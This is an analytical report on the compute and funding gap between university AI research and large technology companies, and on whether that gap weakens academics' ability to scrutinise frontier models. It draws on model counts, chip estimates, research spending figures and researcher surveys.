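# The Compute and Funding Gap Between University AI Research and Large Technology Companies, and Its Effect on Academic Oversight

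## How large the gap is and what academic oversight means

The compute gap in artificial intelligence (AI) is the difference between the computing power available to university researchers and that available to the largest technology companies. It comes with a funding gap, and both are recent. *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024), a policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports that until 2014 universities produced more notable machine learning models each year than any other sector. The brief puts the cost of Google's first transformer, the type of model behind today's chatbots, at under $1,000 in 2017, and the cost of the computing for Google's Gemini Ultra at almost $200 million in 2023. Companies such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now build nearly all of the most capable systems. Universities employ people who can examine these systems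 without working for the companies that sell them, but researchers disagree about how much the gap prevents them from doing so.

Most of that disagreement concerns foundation models, which are large models that a developer trains on broad data and that many people then adapt to many uses. The language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples, and the most capable ones at a given time are called frontier models. Such a model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which are set by training in two stages. The first stage, pre-training, is usually much larger than the second. The model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each batch to improve the predictions. Post-training then makes the model usable through further training on selected examples (fine-tuning) and reinforcement learning,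 in which the algorithm strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. Running the finished model to answer users is called inference.

All of this uses compute, the computing power needed to train, run or study AI models. The basic unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. Researchers measure a training run's size in total FLOP and a chip's speed in FLOP per second. Most of this computing happens on GPUs, chips that carry out many operations at once.

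How much outsiders can learn about a finished model depends heavily on how its developer releases it. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines, inspect its internal activity and retrain it. Many other models are available only through an API, which lets outsiders send inputs to the company's servers and receive outputs, but not see what happens in between.

### What academic oversight consists of

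Academic oversight means independent testing, criticism, publication and expert advice by university researchers that can hold AI developers to account. Researchers may test a model for errors, bias or dangerous abilities, or repeat a company's own measurement to check the advertised result. Publication also matters because many people inside companies run good tests but cannot release results that would embarrass their employer. Stanford HAI's 2024 brief bases much of its case for universities on the argument that academics pursue scientific knowledge rather than profit and can study questions with no immediate commercial use.

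Universities can also build alternatives to company models. A model with public weights, data and training code lets outsiders study what companies keep private, and it shows legislators that a different design is feasible. Some academics advise governments as expert witnesses, committee members or temporary officials. Universities also train the people who will later judge the technology in ministries, newsrooms and companies' own safety teams. The hardware needed for these activities ranges from none for testimony to a parliament to what may be thousands of chips for a competitive model.

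None of them gives a university any power to compel a company. A professor cannot demand internal documents, inspect a data centre, delay a release or impose a fine. If a developer refuses access, the researcher must work with whatever the public can use. Academic findings therefore take effect through other people's actions, such as a company repairing the flaw, a customer leaving, a journalist asking questions or a regulator using its legal powers. People who call universities a check on AI companies mean this indirect influence, which depends on the findings being credible and on somebody with power paying attention to them.

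### Who builds the notable models

The most widely cited measure of the gap is a count of notable AI models by type of developer. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual statistical survey, lists 95 such models for 2025. Companies alone built 87 of them (91.6%), companies and universities together built five, other kinds of organisation built two, and universities alone built one.

The count of notable models comes from a dataset that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, curates by hand. A model qualifies if it advanced the state of the art, has historical significance or attracts many citations, among other criteria. The first criterion favours whoever can afford the largest training runs. Stanford HAI warns that the dataset is not a census of AI models, and academics release many models that never enter it. The figure of one therefore measures how often a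 university, on its own, produces a model that Epoch's staff judge to be important, not how much AI research universities do.

Stanford HAI's earlier brief counted 51 notable models from industry and 15 from academia in 2023. By 2025 the academic count had fallen to one. Some of the drop may be an artefact, since Epoch keeps adding older models to the dataset and a university model from 2025 has had little time to collect citations. The count of one also excludes joint models, to which several universities contributed. Tsinghua University, the University of Illinois and two Hong Kong-linked institutions all appear in the AI Index's tally by organisation for 2025. Crediting academia with every joint model would still give it only six of 95.

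Companies have meanwhile become less open about what they build. Developers made 45 of the 95 models available through an API, the most common form of release, and withheld the training code for 80. Stanford HAI adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, training data size or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive systems. The compute gap and this information gap have grown at the same time, so their effects are easy to confuse.

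### Chips

Counting chips is harder than counting models, because companies rarely publish how many they have and the chips differ in speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) accounts for speed by converting every fleet into H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia GPU with a peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, a fast, low-precision format. Epoch divides each chip's 8-bit peak by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

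Secrecy is the harder problem. Epoch works from indirect evidence such as electrical capacity and spending on cloud services, feeds the uncertain quantities into a simulation that draws thousands of possible values, and reports the median with a range that should contain the truth nine times in ten. Some guesswork goes into the inputs, as Epoch acknowledges. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published in September, gives these estimates for the end of 2025:

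| Developer | Compute used, median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either is almost equally likely to rank first. OpenAI's figure is one of the more reliable because the company has disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold over those two years, after accounting for faster chips.

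These figures describe the compute a developer uses, which can differ greatly from what it owns. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent nearly all of their compute from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns about five million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, uses perhaps a third of that. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports Google's statement that about half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud business. Part of the remainder runs services such as recommendation systems. Comparing Google's whole fleet with a university cluster would therefore overstate the gap in research compute. Compute used is a better measure, though it still combines research with serving customers. OpenAI split its 2025 compute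 about evenly between research and development and inference.

The best-equipped universities publish their GPU counts. Harvard's Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence, announced in March 2026 that its cluster would grow to 1,144 GPUs that spring. John (2026), in *Massive Increase of Computing Power for Kempner Institute at Harvard*, lists 424 H200s, 384 H100s, 192 RTX PRO 6000s and 144 older A100s. None of these has higher peak 8-bit performance than an H100, so the cluster amounts to at most 1,144 H100-equivalents. The University of Texas at Austin has more. UT Austin's *UT Eclipses 5,000 GPUs To Increase Dominance in Open-Source AI* (2025) reports over 5,000 GPUs as of November 2025, including more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Each of these Blackwell chips has about 2.5 times the peak 8-bit performance of an H100, so the Texas total is roughly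 11,000 H100-equivalents.

But the Texas number includes Horizon, a supercomputer that the Texas Advanced Computing Center's *NSF LCCF Horizon Supercomputer To Power Breakthroughs for the Nation's Leading Scientists* (2025) describes as a national resource due to start production in spring 2026. Researchers across the country share it, and many of them simulate climate or molecules. The university reserves a little over 1,000 of its GPUs for its own Center for Generative AI.

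Taking the medians, OpenAI at the end of 2025 used at least 1,500 times as much compute as the enlarged Harvard cluster offers and roughly 160 times as much as everything in Texas. If we count only the half OpenAI devotes to research and development, the ratios fall to about 760 and 80. The gap is this large even though these universities are among the richest in the field. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025) found that shared campus clusters at leading American universities are small even compared with national research facilities. According to Stanford HAI in 2024, the typical academic with any access to GPUs has between one and eight.

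The gap also appears to be widening. Harvard announced the purchase of its 384 H100s in 2023, and a 2026 expansion slightly more than doubles the Kempner cluster, from 528 GPUs to 1,144. That is a large investment by academic standards, but it is slow growth compared with a company whose compute quadruples every year.

### Money

Comparing money is more error-prone than comparing chips because the headline figures cover different things. The largest figure is for capital expenditure, the money companies spend on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) adds up the October guidance from Amazon ($220 billion), Google ($195–205 billion), Meta ($135–145 billion) and Microsoft ($170 billion) to get $720–740 billion for 2026. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that funds basic research, requests $655 million for AI across the agency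 in its *FY 2026 Budget Request to Congress*, compared with $636 million in 2024.

The corporate total is more than a thousand times the NSF total, but that ratio means little because the two totals cover different things. The corporate total includes data centres that will serve paying customers for years and, in Amazon's case, warehouses. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out that some of the AI spending goes to leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems rather than to new compute. The NSF total covers many kinds of research, and *Artificial Intelligence*, the chapter of NSF's request that sets out the total, notes that it may overlap with other programmes. NSF is also not the only public funder.

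Capital expenditure also leaves out what companies spend on renting compute. Anthropic spent only $482 million on capital items in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), an article on the company's securities filing. Its compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter alone. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* shows that the company's bill for compute and infrastructure had reached nearly $10 billion by the third quarter.

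Comparing research spending on both sides is fairer. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, a federal agency, surveys both companies and universities. Its *Companies with domestic R&D paid for by the company and others* reports that US companies performed $37.0 billion of AI research and development in 2022. Its *Universities Report 8.1% Growth in R&D Expenditures in FY 2024* (2026) puts all university research in computer and information sciences at $3.6 billion in the 2023 fiscal year and $3.96 billion in 2024, of which the federal government paid $2.6 billion. The ratio of company to university spending is about ten to one. Both surveys cover research spending in general, not just computing.

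That ratio probably understates the difference. The university figure covers every branch of computer science, from databases to cryptography, although it omits AI work in engineering and medical departments. The company figure is from 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that year. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* puts OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development at about $5 billion in 2024, with $9 billion projected for 2025. So in 2024 OpenAI spent more on research compute alone than all American universities together spent on computer science research.

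### What the gap means for a training run

A short calculation turns these quantities into time. The length of a training run is

training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP per second × share of peak achieved)

The last term accounts for the time chips spend waiting for data or for one another. A share of 40% is a reasonable assumption for a well-run job.

Suppose a researcher has four A100 chips. Each has a peak of 312 teraFLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a format developers have long used for training. If the chips run at 40% of that peak, together they deliver 4 × 312 × 10^12 × 0.4, or about 5 × 10^14 FLOP per second. The largest training run with a published estimate is that of Grok 4, from xAI (now SpaceXAI), which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The four chips would need about 10^12 seconds, or 32,000 years, to perform that much computation.

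The table applies the same formula, including the 40%, to the larger machines. The calculation uses half the 8-bit peak of an H100 or H200 as its 16-bit peak. It also relies on the unrealistic assumption that each owner or tenant stops all other work.

| Hardware | Time for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|
| Four A100s | 32,000 years |
| 400 H200s, about the most Harvard's Kempner Institute offers one project | 100 years |
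| All GPUs at UT Austin, about 11,000 H100-equivalents | 3.6 years |
| OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 | 8 days |

The gap would still be very large even if the estimate of the run's size were well off. For Claude Opus 4, a 2025 Anthropic model, Epoch AI gives an estimate that it labels speculative, with a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Four A100s would need between 3,000 and 13,000 years to do that much computation. Grok 4 is also unlikely to remain an outlier. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model above 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI extrapolates to about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

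The formula overstates what the small machine can do in one respect, because it accounts for chip speed but not memory. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes 2,000 gigabytes to store. Four A100s have at most 320 gigabytes of memory, so the training run that the formula puts at 32,000 years could not start on that hardware.

It also covers only the final run. Before that, developers try out designs, data mixtures and training recipes at smaller scale, and Epoch estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into such experiments. So a university that borrowed enough chips for one frontier-sized run would still not have enough compute to work out how to do it well, unless a company had published the recipe.

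## The view that the gap has cost universities their role as a check on companies

Some researchers conclude from figures like these that universities can no longer do much to hold AI companies to account. They argue that academics leave topics that depend on large models because universities don't have enough compute. Companies then build the models, decide what to release and do most of the testing. With fewer independent people examining the technology, its faults are more likely to go unnoticed or stay known only inside the company.

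Large datasets document who publishes AI research and who builds models. None of the main studies directly tests whether independent scrutiny declines when fewer academics build models, so that last step of the argument is an inference.

### The origin of the "compute divide"

In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) used the term "compute divide" for unequal access to computing power in AI research. They asked who gained and who lost when the field came to depend on specialised hardware. They date the turning point to 2012, when AlexNet, an image-recognition model trained on GPUs, won the ImageNet contest. The result surprised most experts, so Ahmed and Wahed treat the contest as a natural experiment, a sudden change that neither universities nor companies had planned for.

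Their data cover 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. Ten of the conferences were in AI, and the other 47 were in fields that deep learning had barely affected, such as mobile computing. Generalised synthetic control, a statistical method, uses those 47 to estimate how many papers each group would have published at the AI conferences without the events of 2012. It fits the trends in the other fields to each AI conference's record before 2012 and projects them forward. The estimated effect is the difference between that projection and the actual count.

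| Group | Change in papers per AI conference per year |
|---|---|
| 46 technology companies in the Fortune Global 500 | +44 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40 |
| Universities ranked 51–200 | no clear change |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −6 |

The researchers found no effect when they pretended that the shock had come in 2009 or applied the method to software engineering conferences. These checks make a fairly convincing case that deep learning changed who publishes at the top AI venues.

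It is much less clear that universities lost out to companies. The fifty highest-ranked universities gained almost as much as the large technology companies, and most of the companies' growth came from joint work. Each year, companies published about 41 additional papers per conference with university co-authors, compared with eight on their own. When Ahmed and Wahed divided the credit for each paper among its co-authors, universities ranked 51 to 200 lost ground too. The study therefore shows a widening divide between rich institutions, which include both the companies and the leading universities, and poor ones.

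The method also does not isolate the effect of compute. Deep learning made large datasets and a small pool of specialists more valuable too, and big companies had more of both. To isolate compute, the researchers compared publication counts with OpenAI's yearly estimates of the compute used to train leading models. As those estimates rose, company participation increased much more steeply than that of top universities, while participation by lower-ranked universities fell. But the estimates form a single series for the whole field, so anything else that grew quickly after 2012, such as salaries for AI researchers, could produce a similar pattern. The wording of the papers is somewhat better evidence. Large companies and top universities mentioned GPUs more often than lower-ranked universities, which wrote more about older methods and computational cost.

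In the 2020 paper, Ahmed and Wahed's concern about oversight is mainly about who does the research. They argue that a small, unrepresentative set of institutions is more likely to overlook bias, and they cite earlier evidence that company research is harder to reproduce. They also concede that a division of labour between companies and universities could be useful, and that nobody yet had concrete evidence of how the companies' growing presence would affect the field.

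### From papers to people and models

By 2023 the argument had expanded beyond conference papers to include where AI PhDs work and who builds AI models. Ahmed, Das and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*, cite nearly 70% as the share of AI PhDs who choose industry over academia, up from 21% in 2004. Companies' share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Companies, alone or with university partners, held the best result on standard AI benchmarks 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time from 2020.

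Proponents of the wider version of the argument also held that AI work does not divide neatly between universities and companies, although some had hoped it would. In many sciences, universities do most of the basic research and companies turn it into products, but in AI the same model can be both a scientific advance and a product. Google's transformer, for example, was a research advance that companies used in their products almost at once. A company that dominates the applied work can therefore steer the basic research as well.

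Ahmed and colleagues note that some faults, such as toxic language, may become evident only in larger models. A researcher who can afford to study only small ones could miss them. Outside audits are a possible remedy. In 2018, for example, an academic and a Microsoft employee documented gender and racial bias in commercial face-recognition systems. But an auditor needs either access to the company's system or the means to build something comparable, and a university may have neither.

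This led to a more modest goal than restoring universities' former share of AI research. Universities would need only enough capacity to audit company models or build alternatives in the public interest. A few well-equipped groups might be enough for that, so a falling academic share of models is weak evidence that universities fall short.

### The 2024 study

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case that the compute gap threatens academic scrutiny. From 650 notable machine learning models, it selects the quarter that used the most training compute relative to other models of the same period. Academic laboratories built about 65% of these models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Teams with only company researchers built around 81% in 2022.

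The gap was wider still for the largest models. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, companies working alone built 16 and academic institutions working alone built one. The largest model of this general kind from an academically led team was ProtT5-XXL, which was trained on protein sequences. Although its developers had access to supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government facility, they used less than 1% of the compute used to train the largest company model.

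The choice of models could have biased these figures. A model can enter the underlying dataset because many people use it, which favours companies with many customers. Besiroglu and colleagues reduced that bias by dropping models that qualified only through wide use or prominent deployment, but the remaining criteria still tend to favour large training runs. Universities' share can also fall because companies have entered the field, even if universities build as many models as before. Still, a drop from 65% to 10% is too large to dismiss, and it fits the hardware figures, so the case that universities have mostly stopped building the largest models is strong.

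The gap in computing power is far smaller in ordinary research papers than between whole organisations. At the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, teams with company authors reported using hardware about five times as powerful as that of other teams. Most published research, even from companies, evidently does not need a frontier-sized cluster.

### Do academics leave compute-intensive topics?

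The second step of the argument is that academics move away from topics that need a lot of compute. Besiroglu and colleagues test this with about 1.2 million publications in the 25 largest subfields of machine learning. They search the abstracts for words that suggest large-scale computing and compare how often these appear with the share of papers written only by academics. Between 2012 and 2021, a 10% rise in such words was associated with a 1.73% fall in the academic-only share. The fall was larger in natural language processing (2.43%) and in language modelling (2.76%). Over the same period, these words became 33.0% more common in company abstracts and 17.8% more common in academic ones.

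Counting words is a crude substitute for measuring compute. The researchers chose words they expected to indicate heavy computing from the abstracts of papers that presented large models. "GPU" and "trillion" are reasonable choices, but "size", "memory", "days", "costs" and "engineering" could all appear in a paper about making do with little hardware. The list also includes "GPT", "Megatron" and "GShard", which are names from OpenAI, Nvidia and Google. Since companies wrote many of the abstracts the words came from, the count may partly reflect how company researchers write. The team reports that the general pattern holds under reasonable changes to the list. That reduces the concern about a few doubtful words, but does less to address a vocabulary that leans towards companies throughout.

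The correlation also does not establish the cause. Besiroglu and colleagues list several reasons for the gap besides money. Large clusters need specialist engineers, whom universities rarely employ, and PhD students tend to work alone or in small teams. Academics may also find small improvements in a well-explored area less interesting than companies do. If academics left mainly because of taste or because their colleagues had taken jobs in industry, giving universities more chips would bring few of them back.

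Many researchers studied models that companies had released. The main example is Google's language model BERT, which anyone could download after its release in 2018. The number of NeurIPS papers that studied BERT or its close relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, reaching 65, or about 3% of the conference's papers. This count excludes papers that used BERT only as a point of comparison. Research on how BERT worked became common enough to get its own name, "BERTology".

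Besiroglu and colleagues cite BERT as an example of how companies can influence the research agenda by choosing which models to release. Their concern is fair, because a company can also release nothing. But BERT fits poorly with the claim that scrutiny shrinks. Many academic groups could not easily afford to train such a model, yet outsiders examined BERT in great detail once they had the weights. Some of the 65 papers may have come from company researchers, and some adapted BERT rather than looking for faults in it. Even so, the episode shows that researchers who cannot build a model can still study it if they have the weights.

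### Code release

A company's published research is easier to check if the code is released with it. Besiroglu and colleagues took a random sample of 565 NeurIPS papers and analyzed the 94 that presented a new machine learning model. Code had been released for 69 of those 94 (73%).

The researchers then estimated how release varied with the proportion of authors from industry, allowing for the year and the number of authors. They found that a paper written entirely by company authors had 21.9% of the odds of a paper written entirely by academics. Odds are easy to misread as probabilities. They are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so the result needs converting before it means much. All-academic teams released their code 81.4% of the time:

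academic odds = 0.814 ÷ 0.186 ≈ 4.38

company odds = 4.38 × 0.219 ≈ 0.96

company release rate = 0.96 ÷ (1 + 0.96) ≈ 49%

The estimated code release rate therefore falls from about 81% to about 49%, a drop of 32 percentage points, or 40% in relative terms. Besiroglu and colleagues understate this result in one passage, where they describe industry-only teams as "about 32% less likely" to release their code.

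The estimate is also very imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95% range for the odds ratio of roughly 0.05 to 0.9. With the academic rate fixed at 81.4%, the company rate could be anywhere from 19% to 80%. So the data support the direction of the difference (p = 0.035) but barely constrain its size. Timing mattered at least as much as who wrote the paper, since the odds of release in 2021 were about eight times those in the sample's reference year.

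Code release is only a small part of openness. The sample contains only work that companies chose to publish at an academic conference, so it leaves out models that companies never described in a paper. The comparison may therefore make companies look more open than they are. The AI Index's count of withheld training code suggests that secrecy is now common among the models that matter most, although it does not compare companies with universities.

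*Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) compares about 9,250 papers from four areas of AI. Of the academic-only papers, 23.2% had gone from preprint (a version posted online before peer review) to full publication, compared with 14.3% for mixed teams and 4.7% for company-only teams. Companies thus appear to put less of their work through outside review, though the company-only group was small, at about 5% of the sample. Every paper in the sample had public code, so the study cannot show whether companies release code less often.

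### Companies' reasons to test their own models

Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge that companies have good reasons to look for faults themselves. A developer that understands where its model fails can build a more useful product. Companies can also examine a system in actual use, at a scale that a university would struggle to reproduce. If these incentives were strong enough, a decline in academic testing would matter less.

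Besiroglu and colleagues doubt that companies have enough incentive to examine the risks of their own AI systems. Customers cannot easily judge these risks, so they do not reliably reward the safer product. Regulators also have trouble judging them, which makes safety rules hard to write and enforce. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, affect society at large but have little effect on the developer. And a company that expects to profit from being first has a reason to cut short a slow evaluation.

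Even when a company tests its systems thoroughly, it may withhold the results to protect its trade secrets and reputation. Academics, especially those with tenure, have less to lose from an unwelcome finding. Besiroglu and colleagues cite Timnit Gebru's departure from Google, after a dispute over a paper on large language models, as an example of the risk to company employees.

This part of the case rests mostly on economic reasoning, but other studies are relevant. Ahmed and colleagues searched more than six million peer-reviewed papers from 2010 to 2022 for research on "responsible AI", meaning the ethical and social implications of the technology. Of the companies that had published any AI research, 34.5% had published some on responsible AI. Leading AI companies produced less of it than leading universities did, and less than their output of conventional AI research would suggest. Company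 patents seldom cited responsible AI research.

Those results give some support to the view that market incentives are weak, but they do not show how carefully the frontier developers test. The 34.5% figure counts a small company with one AI paper the same as Google. The data end in 2022, and some leading companies published as much responsible AI research as elite universities. Papers and patents also exclude testing that a company keeps private, which is a serious limitation for a study of companies' behaviour. Unpublished tests, however, do not much help outsiders judge whether a company's product is safe.

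The kind of testing matters as well as the amount. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compares 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and six American universities. Chesterman and Loy summarise its findings in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They report that company research concentrates on work done before release, such as alignment and evaluation, while problems that arise in use, including bias, get less support. So even a company that tests diligently before release may leave much for others to examine afterwards.

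### The missing measure of scrutiny

The argument is weakest at its final step. Besiroglu and colleagues measure who builds large models, who writes about compute-intensive topics and who releases code, but they do not measure scrutiny. Measuring it would mean counting, for example, how many independent evaluations each major model receives, how many serious faults outsiders find and how often companies fix them. They are suitably cautious on this point, writing that academia "will likely play a smaller role" in critical evaluation.

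Academic participation could fall as a share of the field while the total amount of scrutiny grew. Academic-only teams still wrote about 79.5% of the papers in Houssard's sample, and a fast-growing field can gain critics every year even as companies expand faster. Defenders of the argument can fairly reply that the need for scrutiny has grown too. Ten good independent studies might be plenty for a laboratory curiosity but far too few for a system with hundreds of millions of users. But this reply also depends on quantities that nobody in this debate has measured.

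Besiroglu and colleagues argue that models and code would spread more widely if academic laboratories held most of the compute. Trends in how widely they spread can neither establish nor refute this claim, because it concerns a hypothetical world. Company secrecy is also a rival explanation. If outsiders examine a model less thoroughly because they cannot see inside it, a larger university cluster would not change that. The paper's remedies reflect this, since they include controlled access to company models and third-party audits as well as public compute.

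Later writers have tended to be less cautious. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, credits the 2024 paper with showing how unequal compute threatens independent scrutiny, but the paper only infers this. He is more careful in his own claim that groups without industrial-scale compute can study efficient methods, smaller models and applications, but "may be unable to reproduce, scrutinise, or challenge claims about frontier systems". Reproducing a frontier training run clearly takes a frontier-sized cluster, but challenging a claim about the finished model may take only access to it and a good test, so reproduction, scrutiny and challenge should be assessed separately.

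Other recent versions of the argument focus less on chips. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes safety research as moving from universities to AI companies and non-profits, which have more resources and can work faster. When the work moves to an independent non-profit, universities lose part of their role, but the public does not necessarily lose a check on companies. Chandar and Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, worry more that universities are losing professors and students, and with them the expertise needed to govern the technology. They add that company researchers use models months ahead of anything the public can see. Even an academic who tests each new model on the day of its release would therefore be months behind the people who built it.

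*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) is less pessimistic about academic research in general. It grants that few universities can build and operate systems at the scale companies do, but observes that academics have often responded to scarcity with ideas that others later scaled up.

Chesterman and Loy accept most of this view's premises but do not conclude that universities have lost their role as a check on companies. They argue that universities face growing difficulty in "interrogating, reproducing, or contesting" proprietary models, which erodes universities' authority as independent judges of knowledge. They advise universities to stop competing at the technological frontier and concentrate on evaluating research, documenting where knowledge comes from and acting as a counterweight to private interests. For AI models, this advice can work only if evaluating a model takes far less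 compute than building one.

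## The view that useful university research needs little compute

Other researchers think that shortages of skilled people and good data, and poorly chosen questions, hold back most university projects more than a lack of computing power does. Some add that academics with few GPUs turn to theory, to training methods that need less compute, and to controlled experiments, which change one factor at a time to find out what causes a system's behaviour. Companies in a hurry to release their next model often neglect such work, so universities may contribute most when they don't imitate companies.

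### What researchers say holds them back

The main evidence is a mid-2022 survey of AI researchers in the United States by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) analysed 410 complete and 123 partial responses in *Resource Democratization*. Of those who finished the survey, 274 worked in academia and 120 in industry.

The survey asked respondents about the project from the previous five years that they thought had contributed most to their field. Ninety percent said specialised knowledge, talent or skills had been very or extremely important to its success, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. These ratings are not very informative on their own, since hardly anyone would call skill unimportant. Respondents also had to choose what they would pay for first if their current project's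 budget doubled. About half (52%) would hire researchers, programmers or engineers, around a fifth would buy compute, and a similar share would collect or clean data.

Respondents also reported that, over the previous two years, they had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of compute. About 43% had never turned down a project for lack of compute, but 76% had at least sometimes revised one for that reason.

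The comparison between sectors surprised the researchers. Academics had spent significantly less than industry researchers on their most compute-intensive project but did not differ significantly from them in GPU-hours, the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours they ran (p = 0.200). Part of the explanation is that 82% of academics used machines on their own premises, compared with 52% of industry researchers, and someone whose university has already paid for the hardware may report a cost of zero. Academics were not significantly more worried than industry researchers that a lack of compute would limit their future contributions. According to CSET's own report on the survey, most academics did not see compute as a major reason to leave for industry.

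If people are the scarcer resource, money to pay them should help more than chips. When Gelles and colleagues asked what the government could usefully provide, more respondents chose grants (325) than computing (268). Grants have since become harder to win. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that the NSF made about 20% fewer new awards in the 2025 fiscal year, although its total funding held steady, and that the success rate of applications fell from 26% to 19%. It adds that professors with heavy teaching loads and little administrative support also lack time, which a GPU cluster would not provide.

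Micah Musser, who worked on the survey, discussed its policy implications in a 2023 opinion piece in The Hill, *To promote AI effectively, policymakers must look beyond ChatGPT*. He pointed out that the familiar graphs of rapidly growing compute come from a database of notable models, in which about three quarters of the 25 most recent entries with compute figures were language models. Most AI researchers work on something else. He named safety research as a field that often needs little compute and that companies were neglecting. The claim of neglect no longer fits safety work before release, where company research concentrates, but it still fits problems that arise in use.

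### How far the survey can be trusted

The response rate was very low. Gelles and colleagues had email addresses for 27,172 authors of papers in leading AI journals and conferences and for 3,894 industry researchers:

complete responses: 410 ÷ (27,172 + 3,894) ≈ 1.3%

complete and partial responses: 533 ÷ (27,172 + 3,894) ≈ 1.7%

Excluding dead addresses would raise these response rates a little. A low rate does not by itself bias the results, but it could allow substantial bias if people with a particular view of compute were more likely to answer. The direction of any bias is hard to guess. People frustrated by a lack of GPUs might have been more likely to respond, in which case the true level of concern would be even lower. CSET's *Compute Survey 2022*, the public archive of the survey materials, reports that adding 47 responses recruited through personal networks did not change the core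 results. This is only mildly reassuring, because those people were not a random sample either.

Most of the academics on the researchers' list had published in a leading AI venue between 2016 and 2021, so the list would also leave out most people who gave up on such work because they could not afford it.

The survey also predates ChatGPT by a few months. Language models have since become central to far more AI research, and they need far more compute than most of the projects respondents had in mind. Gelles and colleagues say their samples of language modellers and heavy compute users were too small for strong conclusions about either group.

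GPU-hours are a poor measure of computing power. An hour on an RTX 3090, a desktop chip common in universities, counts the same as an hour on an A100, which is more than four times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic. Equal GPU-hours could therefore represent very different amounts of compute, and the hardware that NeurIPS authors reported in 2021 suggests that they did. The categories were also too coarse to show the extremes. The highest category began at 500,000 GPU-hours, while a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, like Grok 4's, would take about 350 million GPU-hours on H100s at 40% of their peak speed.

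The budget question has a similar limitation. Doubling a typical academic budget might pay for one more researcher or a few more GPUs, and most people would prefer the researcher. But that choice involves only slightly more compute, so we can't infer from it what academics would do with a thousand times more, which is closer to the difference between a university and a frontier developer.

Respondents who already used a lot of compute worried most about having enough of it, especially the academics among them. In AIhub's *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), an interview about the survey, Gelles and Kinoshita suggest that this is because academics with little compute have already found ways to work without it and settled into subfields and projects that need less. One respondent described choosing such work on purpose and saw "several lifetimes worth of projects in these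 areas".

I find this explanation convincing, and it weakens the survey as evidence against the compute gap. If academics choose topics that suit their hardware, they will report few problems with it, even when it has limited what they study. The survey supports the claim that most academics can do work they value with the compute they have, but it cannot show that they would have chosen the same work with more.

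### Training a model on university hardware

Academics who do want to train language models may be able to do more than they assume. For *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) asked academics what hardware they had and then measured how long it would take to train well-known models on it.

Their April 2024 survey drew 50 responses from 35 institutions worldwide. Respondents could typically use one to eight GPUs for days, or at best weeks, at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Buying is usually cheaper for a university than renting. A machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000, while reserving an equivalent one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. But 41% of respondents said their cluster did not support running one job across several machines, which limits the size of model they can train.

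Two thirds of respondents rated their access to GPUs at three or lower on a five-point scale, where three meant they could run many but not all of the experiments they wanted. These ratings look more negative than the Georgetown results. The boom in language models may explain the difference, but so may recruitment through word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels. About 60% of respondents were PhD students, who may have less hardware than their professors.

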